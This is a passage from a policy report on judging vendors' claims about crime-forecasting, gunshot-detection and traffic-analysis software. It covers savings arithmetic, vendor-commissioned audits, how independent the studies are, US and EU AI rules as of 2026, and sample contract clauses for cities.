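| Officers' pay | $167,700 | $202,500 |
| Additional analyst and records time | $16,900 | – |
| Vehicles | $8,200 | $8,800 |
| Software and servers | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $192,742 | $211,253 |

The forecast districts spent $18,511 less, or 8.8%. RAND gives a range of $13,253 to $19,870, or 6–10%.

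About half of the saving depends on an assumption about pay. RAND knew the ranks of the officers in the forecast districts, who earned an average of $32.04 an hour. It did not know the ranks in the other districts, so it assumed a mix that averaged $33.75 an hour. If both groups had earned $32.04, the saving would have been about $8,300, or 4%.

RAND's range is also narrower than its assumptions justify. RAND subtracts the lowest cost estimate for one group of districts from the lowest for the other, and the highest from the highest. But analysts' hours in the forecast districts and officers' pay in the others are separate unknowns, so one could be high while the other is low. Allowing for that, the saving could be from about $3,000 to $30,000.

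Several other assumptions limit what another city can learn from the result:

- RAND assumed that without the forecasts, both groups would have spent the same. It had no records of officers' hours from before the trial to check this.
- The software cost nothing because the department already had the licences.
- The comparison covers seven months of operations and leaves out the planning year in which the department developed its model.
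- Nobody recorded how long analysts spent on the forecasts. RAND estimated between 291 and 873 hours from interviews.

The rest of the saving came from using 13% fewer officer hours. The forecasts may not have caused this reduction, and some of the saving may be the cost of patrols that never took place. Monthly hours in the forecast districts fell by more than half after the first three months, and RAND lists difficulty in finding officers for overtime, the absence of key staff and burnout among the programme's problems.

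RAND concluded that the programme cost less "without affecting crime", but the trial was too small to show that crime was unaffected. Its margin of error runs from about 120 fewer property crimes per district to 90 more. The saving was about $6,200 per district, so if there were 90 more crimes, an average loss of $69 per crime would cancel it. A seller who claims "the same result for less money" needs a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful rise in crime.

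Overtime is normally a good candidate for a cashable saving, because an agency that uses fewer overtime hours pays less. In Shreveport, however, a federal grant paid for overtime in the forecast districts, and the department spent the savings on continuing the programme.

### Turning hours into money

Vendors usually state savings in analysts' time as a percentage, without saying how many hours the work took before. SoundThinking, for example, claims savings of "up to 80%" for crime analysts who use ResourceRouter. Analysts in the Los Angeles trial spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day choosing patrol areas. Cutting that by 80% would save six to eight hours a week, or 15–20% of a 40-hour week, rather than the four days out of five that the claim can seem to promise.

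C3 AI's *Seattle Department of Transportation Advances Vision Zero with AI-Driven Safety Insights* claims that the time needed to analyse collisions fell by more than 90%. The page doesn't give the hours before or after, the number of analysts or any change in spending. According to the page, the department lacked the staff to analyse all its data. Faster software would probably let such a department do more analysis, which could be valuable, but it is unlikely to reduce the payroll.

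A vendor's claim about staff time can contradict the study it comes from. In its summary of the Winston-Salem research, SoundThinking says that officers completed investigations in under 11 minutes for an alert and roughly 30 for a resident's report. But Mares and Buettner report medians of 24.6 minutes for alerts and 17.2 for residents' calls. They think the extra time probably reflects better evidence collection. SoundThinking may have used a different set of incidents, but a buyer who relied on its summary would budget for alerts to take less time than calls, when the study found they took longer.

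#### An example in Port Alder

Suppose that Port Alder has four analysts, each of whom costs $96,000 a year and works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks. That is $50 an hour. New software costs $40,000 a year and saves each analyst six hours a week:

4 × 6 × 48 = 1,152 hours

1,152 × $50 = $57,600

The seller subtracts the licence fee and advertises a net saving of $17,600 a year. The effect on the city's spending depends on how the city uses the hours.

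| Port Alder's decision | Change in annual spending |
|---|---|
| The analysts do other work | $40,000 more |
| The city cuts 400 hours of analysts' overtime at $75 an hour | $10,000 more |
| One analyst retires and the city doesn't fill the post | $56,000 less |

If the analysts do other work in the freed hours, the city saves nothing from its budget and has a new $40,000 bill. The hours may still be worth more than $40,000, for instance if the analysts use them to find a dangerous junction. The evidence for that would be what the analysts found, since the $57,600 figure doesn't measure the value of their new work.

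Leaving a post unfilled does cut spending, but the software accounts for only part of the saving. The city loses 40 hours of work a week, and the software frees only 24. The remaining analysts no longer do the other 16 hours of work.

### Savings that auditors could not find

Police chiefs in England and Wales made a similar calculation on a national scale in May 2025, when they asked the government for about £220 million a year for science and technology (Jacques, 2025, *Better investment in science and technology would free-up 15 million hours*). They based their case on a set of projects that had saved an estimated 347,656 staff hours and £8.2 million in direct costs each year. Similar gains in all 43 forces could save up to 15 million hours a year, worth £370 million, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million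 hours*.

The larger figure seems to come from multiplying 347,656 hours by 43, which gives 14.9 million. That would be right only if each force could save as many hours as all the projects combined. If the projects already covered several forces, or a few large ones, the total is too high.

The chiefs' council describes the 15 million hours as time that forces could save and reallocate, so the £370 million is the value of staff time at about £25 an hour. The government would pay £220 million in cash and get no cash back from those hours. The £8.2 million in "direct savings" also works out at £23.59 for each of the 347,656 hours, close enough to £25 that someone may have priced the same hours and counted them twice. The accounts of the forces involved would show whether this happened.

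Savings can be hard to find afterwards. The National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025), published that November, examined efficiency programmes run by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police in England and Wales. The ministry reported savings of £220 million between 2020–21 and 2024–25, but it could give auditors details for only £25 million, all from the first year, and did not know whether those savings had lasted. An earlier programme, begun in 2015, had cost £373 million and produced savings of £112 million by 2019–20.

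These programmes covered much more than technology, and the other £195 million may have been saved even though records are missing. But the auditors found similar problems with new technology and working methods, including inconsistent evaluations of pilots and little evidence of benefits. A 2023 review identified 38 million hours that the police could save over five years, and the National Audit Office reports limited progress towards saving them. That total averages 7.6 million hours a year, about half of what the police chiefs later said technology could save.

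The audit also helps explain why saving officers' time seldom saves money. Pay takes up an estimated 77% of police funding, but the government wants forces to maintain officer numbers, and officers' terms of employment make it hard to cut their posts. Forces that need to save money are therefore more likely to cut civilian staff. Software that saves officers an hour a day may improve their service, but it will hardly change the budget if the number of officers is fixed.

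An agency can avoid the Home Office's problem if, before signing a contract, it names the budget line that should fall. For each cashable saving, it should record the spending on that line in the year before the product arrived, the expected reduction and the person responsible for making the cut. Its finance department can then check the accounts after one year, and again after three to see whether the saving has lasted.

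## Independence, data access and contract terms

Sellers, buyers and critics of a product can all gain from a particular result. For example, a finance department that checks whether the product saved money works for the city that chose to buy it. A reader therefore learns little from the word "independent" on a report's cover, and can learn more by asking five separate questions.

| Question | What to ask for |
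|---|---|
| Who paid for the study? | The contract or grant, and a list of the evaluator's other work for the seller |
| Who chose the sites, dates and outcomes? | A written plan that is older than the first results |
| Who held the data? | The raw records, or a way for outsiders to request them |
| Who could block publication? | The confidentiality and review clauses |
| Who gains from the result? | The authors' shares, jobs and fees, and any public position they have taken |

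A study can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, two of PredPol's founders helped write the paper on the Los Angeles trial of its software, but the map officers used each day was chosen at random. A bad answer shows a reader what to check first, though the study's figures may still be right.

The same questions apply to the buyer's own studies. By the time the New York City Comptroller audited ShotSpotter, the city's police had spent over $45 million on it and committed another $9 million. Officials who had argued for that spending had a reason to hope the system worked.

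### Customers who had to promote the product

In 2013 PredPol announced a fall in crime in Alhambra, California, which had bought its software the year before for $27,500. According to an SF Weekly report quoted by Techdirt, the contract required the city to "provide testimonials, as requested by PredPol" and to introduce the company to other agencies. Alhambra also had to host visitors from those agencies and take part in joint marketing, including press conferences, trade shows and speaking engagements.

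A testimonial that a contract requires is poor evidence of satisfaction, and a police chief who has praised a product at a press conference will find it harder to report later that it failed. Alhambra's figures may still have been correct, and its police may have been happy to help. Its contract is more than a decade old, so a buyer should ask a seller's reference customers whether their current contracts contain similar duties.

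A reference customer may not be paying for the product. PredPol sent news articles about the success of predictive policing in Los Angeles to dozens of police departments. When SF Weekly requested the contracts between the city and the company, the Los Angeles police said there were none.

### Audits that the seller commissions

SoundThinking's claim that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate rests on audits that the company commissioned from Edgeworth. Edgeworth discloses this on the first page of its reports, but SoundThinking's web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* credits the 0.5% false positive rate to an "independent analytics firm" without mentioning that SoundThinking hired the firm. The page also doesn't answer the question in its title, because Edgeworth checked records and did not test the system.

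The main weakness of Edgeworth Analytics' review of ShotSpotter is that it relied on the company's own records, not that ShotSpotter paid for it. Edgeworth compared ShotSpotter's monthly scorecards with the company's database. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants can check the books against bank statements and other outside records. Edgeworth also had a record of ShotSpotter's rulings on customers' complaints, but its published reports don't include the number the company rejected.

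The number of rejected complaints would be easy to add. In 2022, 0.36% of alerts, or about 970, counted as false. If ShotSpotter had rejected as many complaints about false alerts as it accepted, and all of the customers were right, the figure would be 0.72%. Unreported errors probably matter more, but readers could have used the number of rejected complaints to rule out wrongful rejections as a problem.

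Without the data, readers can't resolve mistakes in the audits either. Edgeworth Economics gives a total of 270,367 alerts for 2022, but a footnote gives 276,132 after excluding seven customer accounts. (The footnote labels this figure 2020, evidently by mistake, since it already gives one for that year.) Removing accounts can't increase a total. This may be a typing error with almost no effect on the accuracy rate, but only Edgeworth or SoundThinking can say which number is right.

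The audits also don't count ShotSpotter's failure to detect a small-calibre weapon as an error, and they define small-calibre as "less than 25mm". Taken literally, that covers every ordinary pistol and rifle. Edgeworth probably meant .25 inches, about 6 millimetres, but if a city copied the definition into a contract, its guarantee would apply to almost no shootings.

Edgeworth Analytics also published a report criticizing a study of ShotSpotter by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil-rights law firm. The criticism may be sound, but the audit and the rebuttal come from the same firm, so a buyer should not count them as two separate sources if a seller cites both.

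SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns against police violence, answers "Not true" to the charge that Edgeworth's audits are unreliable.

### Public money, peer review and critics

Critics are wrong to dismiss all the evidence for ShotSpotter as company research, and SoundThinking has a stronger case when it cites studies it did not pay for. It cites the Kansas City study of alert times, which had a grant from the National Institute of Justice and is part of a project that produced five peer-reviewed articles. The institute also funded the study of Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, and the Camden study of gunshot victims appeared in a peer-reviewed medical journal.

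Independent funding does not guarantee that a seller describes the results correctly. The 93 seconds in Kansas City is the time between the alert and the first 911 call, but SoundThinking lists it as a response-time finding. The company also chose which studies to include in its list, which is marked "For internal and PR agency use". According to the list's introduction, every study comes with a "use with care" note, but the published entries contain only findings and sources.

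Critics' work needs the same scrutiny. SoundThinking reasonably objects that the University of Chicago project on response times had no peer review and that its methodology file was blank. But the project had posted its data, so the company could recalculate the 4.2-minute figure and find the faults in it. Only SoundThinking and Edgeworth can recalculate the 97% figure.

The company is also inconsistent about peer review. It cites the University of Chicago Crime Lab's estimate that ShotSpotter saves 85 lives a year, which the researchers published in a Chicago Tribune opinion article.

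In a better arrangement than most, Fayetteville, North Carolina, commissioned Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice to study the first 18 months of its ShotSpotter system. The researchers used 911 records and the city's open data as well as a tracking workbook from ShotSpotter, so they did not depend entirely on the vendor's data.

### Who can see the forecasts

Outsiders have sometimes been able to study forecasts only by accident. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies. Reporters found them in an unprotected online folder by following a link on the Los Angeles police website. The folder held 7.4 million predictions for dozens of departments and is no longer open to the public.

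A buyer can also keep results secret. NYPD's *Demonstration Project for Predictive Forecasting of Crime* (2015) is a set of letters and agreements between the New York police and PredPol. The police offered to test the company's software for 30 to 90 days on crime data they would supply. PredPol had to take part without payment and sign a non-disclosure agreement whose terms were "not negotiable".

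The test was good in some ways, since the police chose the data and PredPol could not publish a flattering result by itself. But the agreement made everything about the project confidential, including its existence, although the police had already announced it in the city's official newspaper. PredPol needed written permission to disclose anything, even if it did not win a contract. The police had good reason to protect crime records, some of which could identify victims, but they could have done so without keeping the accuracy results secret. Other cities considering the same software could have used those results.

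### What the law required in late 2026

Few AI rules apply to an American city that buys forecasting software. The main federal rule, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers only federal agencies' own use. This White House budget office memo imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes crime forecasting and the detection of "weapons or violent activity", which seems to cover gunshot detection. The list does not name crash forecasting, but it does include safety-critical functions of traffic control systems.

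For high-impact AI, a federal agency must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real-world conditions
- set out the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process
- summarize the direct costs and any expected savings
- get a review from someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system
- monitor the system after it goes live, including for changes to it

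These are sensible duties for a city to copy, with two improvements. The reviewer may work for the agency that wants the product, so a city should use an outsider. An agency that can't see the software's code or data may also send test data to the seller and get the results back, and the seller could tune its model to that data. In a test of forecasts, the city can prevent this by collecting each week's forecasts before the week begins.

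The memo also exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and it lets that officer waive requirements for a particular system. Agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the departments of Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update when the deadline passed. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own AI directive, even a ban on a particular use.

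The European Union's AI Act applies to cities only in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. An American seller therefore has to follow the Act for a customer in Milan but not for one in Chicago.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that ranks streets by burglary risk is generally outside this ban because it makes no prediction about a particular person. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

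The 2024 text also lists high-risk uses. Sellers of systems for these uses must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and state how accurate the system is. The list includes several police uses that assess individuals, tools that set priorities for emergency dispatch, and safety components in road traffic management. It does not name place-based crime forecasting. Software that tracks particular offenders, as Milan's KeyCrime does, is more likely to count as high-risk.

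These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. A European city that signs a contract before then should write the duties into it.

Consumer-protection law, by contrast, applies to what the seller advertises. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other venues. The commission alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and let some school customers cancel their contracts.

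A city that relied on a false claim can complain to the commission or to its state's attorney general. But neither checks a product before a city buys it, and a case may come years after the city has paid, so the contract is the best protection for most American cities.

### Terms that make checking possible

The sample wording below is a starting point for a city's lawyers, who will need to fit it to local law. The numbers are suggestions.

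To check a vendor's forecasts, a city needs to keep them as officers saw them, because the vendor could later rerun an improved model on old dates. For gunshot detection, the records should include sounds that reviewers dismissed.

*The city owns every forecast, alert, risk score and log that the product creates for it, including alerts that the company's staff rejected. The company will keep them unaltered and supply them within 10 working days of a request, in a common file format and at no extra charge. The city may share them with evaluators.*

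An update to a vendor's model can make an earlier test irrelevant. Matthews and colleagues criticize ShotSpotter because nobody has required it to repeat and document its tests when important parts of its method change.

*The company will give the city 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, its data sources, the alarm threshold or the instructions to human reviewers. Each forecast or alert will show the version that produced it. During a test, the company will change nothing without the city's consent, except to repair an urgent fault.*

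**Outcomes.** The plan has to fix the outcome measure in advance, because a seller that chooses it afterwards can choose a flattering one. It also has to fix the number of alarms, because the results can change with that number. PredPol advertised that its software predicted twice as much crime as analysts did, but Techdirt points out that on the company's own chart, the lead shrank to about 9 to 6 as the number of predictions grew.

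*Before the test starts, the city and the company will sign a plan that states the main outcome, the places, the dates, the number of alarms per shift, the comparison and every type of incident to be left out. Neither may describe any other result as the main finding.*

A free trial usually leaves the city with some obligation to the vendor, and an evaluator who hopes for more work from the vendor has a reason to judge the system favourably. The city should budget for the evaluation when it budgets for the licence.

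*The city will choose and pay an evaluator who has not worked for the company in the past three years. The fee will not depend on the result. The company will answer the evaluator's questions and supply data on the same terms as it does to the city.*

**Publication.** The seller should have a chance to correct errors, but neither it nor the police should be able to bury a bad result.

*The evaluator may publish the results, whether or not they favour the product. The city and the company will each have 21 days to comment on a draft. They may ask the evaluator to remove personal data or computer code, but not counts of alarms, events, errors or costs.*

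**Promotion.** The city should be free to praise the product or to criticize it.

*Nothing in this contract requires the city or its staff to endorse the product, recommend it or appear in marketing. If the company publishes a figure based on the city's records, it will also publish the counts, dates and comparison behind it.*

**Penalties.** SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller’s Report* says the company's contracts guarantee that ShotSpotter will detect, locate and report 90% of outdoor gunfire, with financial penalties if it falls short. The company also says the claim that it has no contractual liability for false alerts is "absolutely false". A buyer should ask to see the clause covering false alerts, because a guarantee about missed gunfire, like the one in New York's contract, does not limit them.

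*The company will refund 20% of the quarterly fee if the product misses more than 10% of confirmed outdoor shootings. It will refund a further 20% if, in an unannounced test, it sends gunfire alerts for more than 5% of fireworks.*

**Leaving.** Products can disappear as well as disappoint. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, was winding down in 2024, according to slides from the National Academies workshop.

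*The city may end the contract without penalty on 60 days' notice if the product misses its target in the agreed test, if the company withholds data, or if the company sells or stops supporting the product. Before access ends, the company will deliver a full copy of the city's records and help the city to open it.*

A small city may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but several cities buying together might. A city that has to give some up should keep the terms on data and publication, because it can still hire an evaluator or tighten a target after signing but may never recover forecasts that nobody saved.
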